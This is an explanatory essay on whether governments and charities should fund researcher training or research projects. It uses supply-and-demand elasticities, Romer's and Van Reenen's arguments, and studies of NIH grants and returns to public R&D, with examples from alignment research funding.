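# Should governments pay to train researchers or pay for research projects?

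## How research money can change pay or the number of researchers

Governments and charities fund both research projects and the training of people to carry them out. Where a field has trained scientists looking for work, project money can be used to hire them. Where scientists are scarce, people who study science funding disagree about what to fund. Some want fellowships, training and retraining, some defend project funding, and others say the right mix depends on the budget and on how long the funder can wait. The question matters in alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend), where funders already pay for both.

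A government with $159 million to spend on a field that has too few scientists could offer fellowships, which fund a person to train or do research without tying them to an employer's project. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs such a programme for graduate students. Under its 2026 call for applications, each fellowship provides $37,000 a year for the student to live on and $16,000 a year to the university in place of tuition, for three years. The student can move the award to another university after the first year. Each fellowship costs $159,000 in total, so the government could fund 1,000 of them.

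Or the government could offer project grants, which pay for a specified piece of research and are usually spent mostly on salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which offers such grants for alignment research and has £27 million from public and private funders, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute. The government in the example could fund 318 projects at $500,000 each.

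The fellowships are a supply subsidy, which is public or charitable money that increases the number of people able to do research. Retraining schemes are also supply subsidies, as are training grants, which go to an institution to train a number of students or postdoctoral researchers. The project grants are a demand subsidy, which is money that increases how much research employers want to hire people to do. A tax credit for companies' research spending is also a demand subsidy.

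Many project grants also train people. A professor who wins one often spends part of it on a research assistantship, a paid post for a doctoral student who works on the project. Hiring the student adds to the demand for researchers now and to the supply some years later. In 2024, 41.5% of full-time US doctoral students in science, engineering and health relied mainly on research assistantships, according to *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, a table from NCSES, the NSF's statistics centre. Another 15.0% relied mainly on fellowships and 3.5% on traineeships, the posts that training grants usually pay for. In computer and information sciences, the shares were 44.1%, 12.5% and 1.5%.

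Federal academic research grants covered nearly half of those research assistantships, according to NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, which draws on 2019 data. A good part of American doctoral training is thus a by-product of buying research. Among doctoral students who relied mainly on federal money, the share on research assistantships rose from 55% in 1980 to 63% in 1995, while the share on traineeships fell from 25% to 15%, according to economist Paul Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001).

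### Spending, numbers and pay

Let E stand for what all the employers in a field spend on researchers in a year, N for the number of researchers, and w for their average pay. Then

E = N × w

This is true by definition, so it can't settle the argument by itself. But it shows that E can rise without any change in N, a possibility Romer thought policymakers had missed.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers earning $100,000 a year, for a total pay bill of $100 million, and nobody else can do the work. The government then adds $10 million a year in project grants. Labs that win grants can hire only from labs that didn't, and those labs raise pay to keep their staff. The bidding stops when the same 1,000 people earn $110,000 each, so spending has risen by 10% but the number of researchers hasn't changed.

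A grant programme can look like a success while this is happening, because a funder that checks only its own grantees will see the people they hired but miss the departures elsewhere. The extreme case is a simplification, but there is some evidence for the worry behind it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly.

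### How far each side responds

Most fields are less rigid than that. When pay rises, some people enter the field and some employers decide not to hire. Economists measure each response with an elasticity. The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the number of researchers employers want rises when pay falls by 1%. The textbook *Introduction to Economic Analysis* (McAfee, Lewis and Dale) covers how markets in general settle after supply or demand shifts, and the result for researchers takes only a few lines to derive.

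Start with project grants large enough that employers want s% more researchers at the current pay. Those researchers aren't there, so pay rises by some percentage, p. The higher pay draws in e·p% more researchers. It also puts some employers off, so the number they want is now up by only s − d·p%. Pay stops rising when the two match:

e·p = s − d·p, which gives p = s/(e + d)

So pay rises by s/(e + d) percent, and the number of researchers rises by e times as much, e·s/(e + d) percent.

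Fellowships work from the other end. Say they make t% more people available at the current pay. There are now more candidates than posts, and pay falls by p%. Employers respond to cheaper researchers by wanting d·p% more of them. Some people respond to the lower pay by doing something else, which leaves t − e·p% more than before. Setting these equal gives

d·p = t − e·p, and so p = t/(e + d)

Pay falls by t/(e + d) percent, and the number of researchers rises by d·t/(e + d) percent.

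The table shows both cases for a 10% shift, using two pairs of elasticities. The values are illustrative and do not describe any actual field.

| | e = 0.2, d = 1 (few people respond to pay) | e = 1, d = 0.2 (employers barely respond to pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand up 10%: researchers | +1.7% | +8.3% |
| Demand up 10%: pay | +8.3% | +8.3% |
| Supply up 10%: researchers | +8.3% | +1.7% |
| Supply up 10%: pay | −8.3% | −8.3% |

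The formulas are approximations for small changes, as the textbook's section *3.2 Supply and Demand Changes* explains, but they are still close for a 10% change. If the elasticities stay constant, the exact rise in the number of researchers is 1.6%, compared with 1.7% in the table, and the exact fall in pay is 7.6%, compared with 8.3%.

Consider again the field of 1,000 researchers on $100,000, with e = 0.2 and d = 1. A 10% rise in demand creates about 100 posts on new projects. In effect, about 83 of them go to researchers whose old employers won't match the new pay of roughly $108,300 and don't replace them. The other 17 go to people new to research. The field's pay bill rises by about $10 million a year, or some $600,000 for each of the 17, and most of that is raises for people who were already there. For small changes, this figure depends only on average pay and the elasticity of supply,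 because one more researcher adds (1 + 1/e) times average pay to the total bill. That is six times average pay when e is 0.2, and twice average pay when e is 1.

Training increases the number of researchers much more in the same field. About 100 more people become available, pay falls to around $91,700, employers hire 83 more researchers, and 17 people go into other work. Employers hire the additional researchers because pay has fallen. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, counts the lower pay as a further advantage of supply policies, since firms do more research when it costs them less. However, researchers who were already in the field lose about 8% of their pay.

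If the elasticities are swapped, most of the training money is wasted. Employers already have about as many researchers as they can use, so they hire only 17 more even when pay falls by 8%. About 83 people who would have done research at the old pay do something else instead. If they trained for research, their departure is called leakage. Project grants add 83 researchers, because many people are willing to enter research for slightly better pay.

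Grants add few researchers if people can't or won't enter the field, and training adds few if nobody wants to hire the people trained. For shifts of equal size, grants add more researchers than training does when e is larger than d, and fewer when e is smaller.

The condition about equal size matters to a government with a fixed budget, because a 10% shift in supply and a 10% shift in demand may not cost the same. At the NSF's price, 100 fellowships have a one-time cost of $15.9 million, and the people they train may do research for decades. The government must pay the $10 million in project grants every year.

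However, 100 fellowships increase supply by 100 people only if every fellow is an additional researcher, meaning someone who does research only because of the programme. That seems unlikely. NSF (2026) offered 2,500 fellowships for the 2026–27 academic year and had nearly 14,000 applicants, all set on graduate study. Many of those it turned down will presumably go to graduate school on other money, as many of the winners would have done. If only one fellow in four is additional, getting 100 additional researchers takes 400 fellowships, which cost $63.6 million.

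Project grants have the same weakness. A lab can spend a grant on work it would have paid for anyway, and demand then rises by less than the grant. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round, which funded 60 projects. This is good evidence that researchers want the money, but much weaker evidence about how many of them would have worked on alignment without it.

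### What the model leaves out

N counts researchers without accounting for differences in their productivity. Van Reenen's case for supply policies depends on new researchers not being dramatically less productive than existing ones. If a field has already attracted most of the people who would be very good at it, 83 more researchers could add much less than 8.3% more research. Higher pay can also be less wasteful than it looks in the table, because a raise that keeps an outstanding scientist from leaving may be worth the money even though it doesn't increase N from the year before.

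The formulas compare a market before the money arrives with the same market after it has fully adjusted. They leave out the adjustment itself, which can take years. A student who applies for an NSF fellowship in October 2026 can start it in autumn 2027 and then has five years to use three years of support. Project grants also take time to add researchers, because the people attracted by higher pay have to train first. Van Reenen thinks the supply of research workers is unlikely to be completely fixed, especially where a country can take in scientists from abroad, but that it could be hard to expand in the short run. In the model, this means e is small at first and grows. The same grant programme might therefore mostly raise pay in its second year but bring in a fair number of new researchers by its eighth, provided the funder is still paying by then.

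The value of e also depends on how broadly the field is defined. A grant for a narrow subject can attract scientists from neighboring subjects fairly quickly, so e for that subject may be high even when the total number of scientists hardly changes. Whether that is a gain depends on what those scientists would have done in their original subjects.

The identity E = N × w also leaves out everything that research money buys besides people. US universities spent $117.6 billion on research and development in 2024. The largest item was pay and benefits, at $51.5 billion, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. That is 44% of the total, or 56% if overheads such as buildings and administration are excluded. Major equipment took $3.6 billion, about 3%. A defender of project grants can fairly reply that better-equipped scientists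 do more research even if there are no more of them. Romer argued that a government with that aim should subsidise the equipment directly, which would cost far less than subsidising whole projects, including salaries.

That answer is persuasive when equipment makes up 3% of costs, but AI companies' costs are split very differently. Epoch AI, a research group, broke down the spending of three of them and found that each spent more on research computing than on staff. It estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-computing costs, though it calls these estimates somewhat speculative. Among Chinese companies, Minimax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year.

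When computing takes so much of the money, project funding can pay for computing as well as people's time, and the Alignment Project offers computing credits alongside its grants. A fall in researchers' pay also reduces an employer's costs by less. At Minimax, staff made up about a quarter of combined spending on staff and research computing, so a 10% fall in pay would have cut that spending by only about 2.5%. Unless employers can easily use people in place of computing, this suggests a low d and therefore a weaker return on training money. But these figures cover whole companies that train large models, and a university alignment project may need far less computing.

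## The case for paying to train more researchers

Romer wrote in 2000 that the US government had subsidised firms' demand for scientists and engineers for twenty years without asking whether universities would supply them. A tax credit for companies' research spending cost about $1 billion a year, as did the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives research grants to small firms. The Advanced Technology Program, which paid part of the cost of companies' research projects, took another $300 million to $400 million.

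Romer calculated that if society earned a 50% return on research, spending another 1% of GDP on it could raise annual growth by half a percentage point. US GDP was then about $10 trillion, so 1% was $100 billion a year. If each research worker cost $200,000 to employ and equip, spending that money would require about 500,000 more workers. Romer thought anyone serious about raising growth that much had to say where those workers would come from.

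Romer separated this question from the usual worry that firms spend subsidies on research they would have done anyway. Even if every dollar of a tax credit leads to a dollar of new research spending, firms can only hire scientists away from each other when the number of scientists is fixed. But Romer assumed a fixed number only as a starting point. The case for training more researchers depends on how universities respond when employers want more scientists.

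### Why universities might not respond

Romer expects a weak response partly because students don't know what scientists earn. A research assistant began applications to the top 10 American graduate departments in each of six subjects, from mathematics to electrical engineering. None of the 60 supplied figures on their graduates' salaries, even after a follow-up request. Of 10 leading business schools, seven sent salary figures in the application packet, and an eighth pointed to a web page when asked again.

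This evidence covers what departments tell applicants, and students may learn about pay in other ways. Romer allowed that undergraduates in the 1990s might have been vaguely aware of new PhDs' poor job prospects and avoided science for that reason, which would mean they were responding to the market. But that can't explain computer science, where job prospects stayed strong. The number of undergraduate degrees in the subject was about the same at the end of the 1990s as in the early 1980s, even though personal computers and the internet had arrived in between.

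Romer saw undergraduate teaching as the main bottleneck. A liberal arts university has professors in many departments, most of whom can't teach science. If many students move from history to physics, the physicists get bigger classes and the historians get smaller ones. Romer expected both to resist, the physicists by keeping standards high and the historians by giving better grades. Data from 21 selective universities fit this explanation. In second-level mathematics courses, 54% of students got an A or a B, compared with 75% in economics and political science, 80% in history and 85% in English. Among white students, 21% entered college planning to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13% graduated in those subjects. The drop was steeper for minority students.

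Mathematics may be harder to do well in, and grades can't show a department's motives. The number of engineering degrees is better evidence. Some departments keep part of the tuition that master's students pay but none of what undergraduates pay, so only expanding the master's programme brings them more tuition money. Between 1981 and 1995, the number of master's degrees in engineering rose by about 70%, while the number of undergraduate degrees was the same in 1995 as in 1981.

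The figures on doctorates support Romer's argument less well. US universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering in the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. The number earned by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreign students doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. Romer read this as a sign of weak domestic supply, which the country made up for with people from abroad. But a lab that needs a chemist can hire a foreign one, and the total number of doctorates grew by half in nine years.

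He also attributed the growth to federal support for university research, which gave professors money to take on more students. In this case a demand subsidy did add researchers, but Romer complained that it trained them for academic posts, which were already scarce, and did little to increase the supply of researchers to private firms.

### Romer's answers to defenders of demand subsidies

Romer proposed subsidising equipment directly, in response to defenders of research subsidies who say that the subsidies also buy equipment. Equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s. Congress could also restrict the grants for firms to additional equipment.

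Grants might also move scientists to better projects. Even if the firm that wins a grant hires scientists away from another firm, the country gains when the winner has the better idea. Romer replied that officials would have to choose projects better than the market does, which even strong supporters of the programmes hesitated to claim. The tax credit is open to every firm, so it doesn't involve choosing projects. Romer's reply is good for commercial research, which was his subject, but much weaker for research that firms have little commercial reason to do, because there the grant-maker only has to improve on a market that would fund very little.

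The most serious defence of paying for research instead of training is that higher pay attracts more researchers in the long run. Romer didn't rule this out, but he wanted its supporters to explain how higher pay would lead universities to train more people. The share of American workers employed as scientists and engineers in research and development rose from about 0.3% in 1950 to 0.8% in the late 1960s, then showed no strong trend, although employers' demand for skilled workers in general kept growing. He also asked whether there was a cheaper way to recruit the same people. Paying for research has to raise pay across the field to attract the few who respond to it, while a training programme can aim at newcomers.

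### College grants, national tests and portable fellowships

Romer suggested that the government spend $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year to increase the supply of scientists and engineers, roughly what it was spending to increase demand for them. One goal was to raise the share of 24-year-old Americans with a degree in natural science or engineering from 5.4% to 8% by 2010 and 10% by 2020. The United Kingdom had already raised its share from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5%.

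American colleges awarded about 200,000 of these degrees a year, and reaching 8% would take about 100,000 more. Romer first proposed spending $1 billion a year on training grants for colleges that could produce them, or $10,000 for each extra degree. Colleges would design their own programmes, and reviewers would judge applications largely by the cost per additional degree. The $10,000 isn't directly comparable to the $159,000 cost of an NSF fellowship, because most people with a bachelor's degree in science aren't researchers. If one in ten of the extra graduates went into research, the cost would be $100,000 per additional researcher, not including graduate school.

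Paying colleges per degree also tempts them to relabel existing degrees as science or to make science degrees easier. Partly to guard against this, Romer proposed national tests of what undergraduates had learned. He modeled them on the advanced placement exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects. Employers and applicants could also use the scores to compare colleges.

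The third proposal was a fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study in any field of natural science or engineering, at any university. About 16,700 students would start each year, so 50,000 would hold a fellowship at any time. This would cost $1 billion a year. Romer wanted students to control the money so that universities would have to compete for them with new courses, including courses that prepared people for jobs in industry. A research assistant has less choice, because the professor's grant pays for a particular project.

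Romer designed the fellowships so that the government could test whether they worked. From the more than 100,000 high-school students who passed the advanced placement calculus exam each year, the government would choose some at random and promise each a fellowship if they first earned a degree in science or engineering. The others might get a computer, to make the arrangement fairer. Because the groups were chosen at random, a higher share of science degrees among those promised fellowships would be an effect of the offer.

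If the government followed both groups into work, the trial could also estimate how many fellows became researchers because of the fellowship, which ordinary programme records can't show. It would not measure the effect on everyone else. In the field described earlier with e = 0.2 and d = 1, training 100 more people lowers pay and sends 17 people into other work. Most of those 17 would be outside the trial or spread across both groups, so comparing the groups would suggest a gain of about 100 researchers when the field had gained 83.

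### What governments did with the proposals

Nobody appears to have run the fellowship trial, but the college grants were put into practice on a much smaller scale than Romer proposed. Lieberman (2001), introducing the Tech Talent bill in the US Senate, proposed competitive grants for colleges that increased their number of science graduates, and credited Romer with helping to think the bill through. The bill authorised $25 million for a pilot, a fortieth of Romer's figure, and its sponsors hoped to raise this to about $200 million a year. The NSF later ran grants of this kind under its Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Talent Expansion Program.

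Romer (2020), in *What It Takes To Be a Leader in Both Basic Science*, told Congress that his paper had led to a bill for portable fellowships, and that the leading research universities and advocates of basic science opposed it even though he had proposed no cut to their grants. The United States had run a similar scheme under the National Defense Education Act of 1958, with rules that kept the strongest universities from taking most of the fellows. Over time, Romer said, funding agencies replaced it with the system professors preferred, in which they hire students to work on their own grants. In an earlier blog comment that Time republished, he wrote that the country would probably be better off scrapping the research tax credit and spending the money on the fellowships.

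The government did pay undergraduates to study science, though it didn't offer the money at random. From 2006 to 2011, the SMART Grant programme gave students from lower-income families up to $8,000 over their last two years of college if they majored in an eligible subject and kept their grades up. In studies of single public university systems, the grants had no significant effect on the choice of major in Ohio, while in Texas they slightly raised the number of third-year students in eligible subjects but not the number who graduated in them.

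Blume-Kohout and Scott (2022), in *Incentivizing STEM participation*, used a national survey instead. They found that the programme raised the share of first-generation college graduates who majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) by about 7 percentage points, but lower retention in STEM jobs offset nearly all of the gain.

SMART Grants went to every eligible student, including those who would have chosen science anyway. Suppose 20 of every 100 students would have done so, and the grant attracts 7 more. The government then pays 27 students $8,000 each, or $216,000 in total, which is about $31,000 per additional science graduate. Romer's grants were meant to avoid this by rewarding colleges only for an increase in science graduates.

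Existing fellowships haven't provided a randomized test either. Freeman, Chang and Chiang, in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, studied records of more than 200,000 people who applied for NSF graduate fellowships between 1952 and 2004. But the NSF picks winners for their promise, so many winners would probably have had better careers than the losing applicants even without the award.

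Some of Romer's themes reappeared in a White House report of July 2026. According to McKenzie (2026), the report argues that American research depends too heavily on elite institutions and fails individual researchers with bold ideas. It also recommends expanding the NSF's graduate fellowships, the closest existing programme to the one Romer wanted. But after a record number of awards in 2026, the NSF expects to make 1,500 in 2027 (Zhang, 2026), one-eleventh of the number Romer proposed. The White House had itself requested deep cuts to the programme for two years running.

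The NSF has also announced a $47 million pilot that will give more than 250 students experience of industrial research during a four-year PhD, according to the American Educational Research Association. Romer had suggested internships in private firms as one sign that graduate training was changing.

### Van Reenen's restatement

Van Reenen restated Romer's argument in 2021 and added that new researchers make research cheaper for every employer. In the chapter published in 2022, he also argued that a subsidy that mainly raises research workers' pay increases inequality, because they already earn more than most people.

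Van Reenen also explains why studies of individual subsidies could make them look better than they are. These studies typically compare firms that received a subsidy with firms that didn't, in the same years. If the subsidy has raised scientists' pay everywhere, both groups bear the cost, so the comparison doesn't show it. Romer's proposed trial has a similar problem, except that it would miss a fall in pay rather than a rise.

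By 2022 there was also more evidence on the effects of expanding universities. Otto Toivanen and Lotta Väänänen found that people who grew up near Finland's new technical universities were more likely to become engineers. They estimated that establishing three such universities led Finnish inventors to obtain 20% more US patents. Universities also do research, so some of the patents may have come from professors or their work with local firms. A reform in Italy gives a more direct test because it changed the entry requirements for science degrees. The number of graduates rose sharply and innovation increased in medicine, chemistry and information technology, though many of the graduates took jobs in fields such as finance.

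Van Reenen thinks admitting more skilled immigrants is likely to bring a high return in the short run. Immigrants make up about 14% of the US workforce and 52% of its STEM doctorates. Skilled immigrants can start work quickly, and another country has already paid for their education, which gives a national government a strong argument for admitting them. A charity that cares about how much research the world does would gain less, because a scientist who moves from Delhi to Boston adds to the total only by doing more or better research there.

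### Talented people who never consider research

Fellowships and higher pay depend on people who already see research as a possible career. Alexander Bell and four co-authors, including Van Reenen, looked for people who don't see it as one. They studied about 1.2 million American inventors, counting anyone named as an inventor on a patent or patent application, and used tax records to find their parents' incomes. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents in the bottom half.

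Better mathematics scores explain only part of why richer children are more likely to become inventors. Among the children for whom Bell and his co-authors had test scores, differences in mathematics scores in third grade, when American pupils are eight or nine, accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. By eighth grade they accounted for just under half, so poorer children seem to fall further behind during their school years. Even among children in the top 5% for mathematics, those from richer families were far more likely to become inventors.

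Bell and his co-authors attribute a large part of the gap to exposure, meaning childhood contact with inventors through family, parents' colleagues or neighbours. About 5.5 in every 1,000 children who grew up around San Jose, in Silicon Valley, became inventors, compared with about 1 in 1,000 around Brownsville, Texas. Good schools could explain that difference, but they are less likely to explain why children from Silicon Valley were especially likely to invent in the technologies its firms specialise in, or why girls were more likely to become inventors in places where more of the inventors were women. Children who moved to an inventive area young were also more likely to invent than those who moved there later.

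If people's career choices depend on what they have been exposed to, barriers to research careers can cause much larger losses than the usual economic model implies. A brilliant child who never meets a researcher may never think of becoming one. The usual model assumes that people know their options and choose the best one, so barriers keep out only people who were nearly indifferent between research and something else, and the most gifted become researchers anyway. Bell and his co-authors estimate that reducing these barriers could quadruple American innovation. Getting close to that figure would also require employers to hire all the new inventors, and whether they would depends on the elasticity of demand.

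The argument raises a problem for fellowships as well as project grants, because a graduate fellowship attracts people who already know enough to apply. Even Romer's early offer would have gone only to teenagers who had passed a calculus exam. Van Reenen concludes that the largest long-run gains are likely to come from finding able but disadvantaged children early. A funder would have to wait for those gains, since a nine-year-old is perhaps twenty years away from a research job.

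Some of the measures are cheap. One large US school district put high-achieving pupils in separate classes, using existing teachers and rooms. David Card and Laura Giuliano found that the mathematics and reading scores of Black and Hispanic pupils there rose by about half a standard deviation, with no sign of harm to other pupils. Mentoring schemes and science competitions aim more directly at exposure, but boys and children from richer families tend to dominate them, and Van Reenen found that hardly anyone had evaluated these programmes.

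Cohodes and Ho's evaluation of STEM summer programmes at an elite technical university may be the closest study to Romer's trial. They randomised offers of places among high-school students from underrepresented groups. The programmes lasted from one week to six months, and some were online. Students offered a place were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to earn a STEM degree. The most intensive programme raised the share who earned a STEM degree within four years by 33%, according to Blueprint Labs, a research group at MIT.

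The students had no promise of money for graduate school, so the trial provides little evidence about fellowships. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from exposure to science. Cohodes and Ho think an important reason for it was that the students learned how college applications work and applied to more selective colleges. Elite colleges have limited places, and some of the applicants who lost places to these students may have studied science too. The trial measured the students' degrees and their predicted earnings, so we don't know how many of them will become researchers.

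## The case for funding research projects

Most of the evidence on training programmes consists of degree counts. Defenders of project funding can point to studies of patents, private research spending and national productivity, outcomes closer to what governments want from science. But few of these studies can show whether the money also raised scientists' pay across the whole market.

### What public research money returns

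The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rank applications for medical research grants by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so some areas of research get more money than others by luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used that luck to measure what grants achieve. They defined each area by a disease and a scientific approach, such as cell signalling in cancer, and looked for areas where unusually many borderline applications had won. An extra $10 million for an area led drug and biotechnology firms to obtain 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

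The patent count includes patents on related work that didn't build directly on the grants. If public money had simply replaced research that firms would have paid for anyway, the total would not have risen. A general rise in pay is much harder to detect by comparing lucky and unlucky areas, because labs in both hire many of the same kinds of biologists. And if a lucky area hires people away from an unlucky one, the gap between them looks like a gain even though no more research is being done.

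Van Reenen, who argues for training more researchers, also helped produce some of the best evidence for demand subsidies. *The intellectual spoils of war* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) studied industries in rich countries and individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, so the study used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on military needs. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. An earlier version put the figure at 4.3%.

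This suggests that public money encourages firms to spend more of their own. But spending on researchers can rise while their number falls. Suppose grants raise researchers' pay by 5% and the elasticity of demand is 0.2. Firms then cut their research staff by 1%, yet their spending on researchers rises by about 4%. The earlier version of the study analysed wages and employment to check for this, and the results suggested that firms had taken on more research staff. It is harder to know whether those people came from industries that got no extra money.

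A study of the whole economy largely avoids this problem, because a scientist who moves between labs adds nothing to national output unless the new work is more valuable. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, identified 257 large changes in research funding at five US federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change was made. They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus, because a recession could affect productivity by itself. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after the other 211.

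They measured the size of each increase by its effect on government research capital, which is the value of past research spending after depreciation. When an increase in nondefence funding raised this capital by 1%, productivity hardly changed for several years but was about 0.2% higher after 15. Some of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the meantime. After allowing for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more research capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. Government research capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so 1% more of it costs 0.06% of GDP. The return is therefore roughly

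0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8

or $1.80 of extra output a year for each dollar of research capital. Their estimates range from $1.40 to $2.10, before subtracting about 16 cents for depreciation. They found no reliable long-run gain from defence research.

The reported outcomes don't include pay, but the extra funding can't all have gone into raises, because productivity would not have risen if it had. The number of researchers also grew by up to 0.5% between three and eight years after the funding increase.

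A pay rise could still make the return look somewhat too high. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust research spending for inflation with a price index for government research and software. If that index reflects researchers' salaries, a pay rise counts partly as inflation, and the research appears to have cost less than the government paid.

The economist Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, compares this result with work by Arnaud Dyèvre, who used patents to work out which agencies' research was most relevant to which firms. Dyèvre estimated that a 1% increase in government research spending raised firms' productivity by about 0.024% after five years. Clancy points out that this gain equals 1.3% of a year's growth, since American output per person grows by only about 1.8% a year. Like other comparisons between firms, Dyèvre's would miss a general rise in scientists'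 pay.

Most of this evidence is consistent with Romer's argument, which also assumes that research has a high return. He used 50% in his calculations, and if the true return is three times that, an additional scientist is worth more too. None of these studies compares a dollar spent on grants with a dollar spent on training, which would be necessary to show that grants are the better use of money.

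The spending that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied also included much more than project grants. The largest increases went to NASA, and much of the money paid companies to do research. The NIH budget covers training grants as well as projects, and some of the funding increases were meant to produce more scientists and engineers. The estimates become much less certain without data from the late 1950s and early 1960s. In those years the space race began and the National Defense Education Act paid for graduate fellowships, so the government was increasing both the demand for researchers and the supply of them.

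### Why one grant may change little

Winning a grant can have surprisingly little effect on a scientist's output. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applicants on either side of the NIH funding cutoff. A standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. They suggested that the effect was small because scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant often find money elsewhere.

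This counts against the idea that each grant creates a project's worth of new research. However, it doesn't mean that a larger NIH budget would produce only 7% of the research it paid for. If a losing applicant gets money from a foundation instead, the foundation has less for someone else, whose research may be lost. Jacob and Lefgren's comparison can't measure that loss. Azoulay and his co-authors come closer to measuring the effect of a larger budget because they add up the results for a whole area of research.

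Medical research awards in the UK show a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found no significant difference in publications or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants, but the successful ones had more research income afterwards. Winning an award seems to help researchers get more funding later, which helps their careers but doesn't necessarily add to science.

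Larger budgets also have to pay for applications that would otherwise have been rejected. The 2009 stimulus gave the NIH unexpected money, and the projects it funded had results 7% to 43% worse than those funded from the normal budget, depending on the measure, according to Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. Clancy estimates that an extra dollar of government research spending brings $2 to $5 in economic benefits, compared with an average of about $5.50 for all research, public and private. Even a $2 return would justify spending more, but it is well below the returns that the study of the whole economy implies.

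### Choosing the subject and being able to stop

A government that wants a malaria vaccine can offer grants for work on one. If it pays for biology doctorates instead, the graduates may work on something else or leave research. Freeman and Salzman report in *Introduction to U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy* that 70% to 80% of scientists and engineers in American industry do work other than research and development. Even among people in industry with doctorates, 45% say that research is neither their main nor their second activity.

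Governments have mostly increased research budgets to pursue particular goals. The budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens examined included funding to land on the moon, reduce cancer deaths and develop lower-carbon energy technologies. Fellowships alone would have been a poor way to meet the deadline for the moon landing.

Still, choosing the subject of a grant gives a funder only limited control over the results. Half of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This suits a government that wants better medicine in general. For a charity devoted to one disease, much of the benefit would go to other diseases, though its own disease might gain from other charities' grants in the same way.

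Supporters of training can reply that fellowships, too, can be limited to a subject, at least while people hold them. And a scientist who leaves research may still be useful. Freeman and Salzman describe evidence that factories become more productive when scientists and engineers make up a larger share of their staff. Engineers at car-parts suppliers, for example, make many small improvements that nobody would record as research. So leakage is only a partial loss for a government interested in economic growth, though it is much closer to a total loss for a funder that wants research on one subject.

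Project grants are also easier to stop. If a line of work fails, the funder can let the grants run out and spend the money on something else, but it can't recover the cost of a doctorate when the subject stops mattering. This is an advantage when nobody knows which subjects will be important in ten years, although broad training also helps with that by leaving scientists free to change direction.

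The ability to stop funding projects also has a drawback, because a student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate has good reason to be wary of a job that may disappear with the next budget. The less people trust the funding to last, the more a funder must pay to attract them. In the American data, government research spending peaks about six years after Congress approves an increase and then declines. After 15 years, the number of researchers has fallen below what it would have been without the increase. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stopped growing, so many people who had trained while it was growing had to compete for scarce money.

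### Learning on someone else's grant

Project grants add to the supply of researchers because professors use them to hire doctoral students. By 1995, most American doctoral students who relied mainly on federal money were training this way. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when a funding increase raised government research capital by 1%, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1% higher about ten years later. The delay fits the time it takes to set up new projects and finish a degree.

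Project grants can also train students, who learn research by working on the funded project. The professor needs the results, and so has a reason to choose capable students and supervise them properly. The government gets research and a trained scientist for the same money. Students with fellowships usually work in labs too, so this benefit isn't unique to grants. The two kinds of funding differ in who decides what the student works on.

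Romer objected that research assistants learn the skills that the funded project requires. A professor with money to study one protein wants someone who can run experiments on that protein. The professor is less concerned with whether the student would be better off learning statistics or how companies develop drugs, and has little reason to ask how many such specialists employers will want in six years. The project needs workers, and doctoral students are cheap to hire.

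The timing of the American funding increases strengthens this objection. The rise in new doctorates peaks after about ten years, but total government research spending starts to fall below its earlier level after ten to twelve. Many of the people trained with the new money therefore graduate just as it is running out. Funding for university research lasts longer than funding for companies, which reduces the problem, but universities have never had faculty posts for all their doctoral graduates. A funder that relies on grants to train people has to keep paying after they graduate, or some of the money it spent on training them won't benefit research.

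Fellowships alone don't solve that problem, because changing who pays for a degree does little to make employers want the graduate. Romer expected students with fellowships to seek out courses that led to jobs, but his survey of graduate departments suggested that students would struggle to find out which ones did.

### Do students follow the jobs?

If students respond quickly to good jobs, a government may not need to pay for much training, because it can create the jobs and students will train for them. Petroleum engineering is an unusually clear example. Oil companies had hired few new engineers for decades, but in the early 2000s they suddenly needed many more and raised starting salaries. Leonard Lynn, Hal Salzman and Daniel Kuehn found that the number of graduates began to rise within two or three years. By 2012, it was five times what it had been in 2005–06, according to Freeman and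 Salzman.

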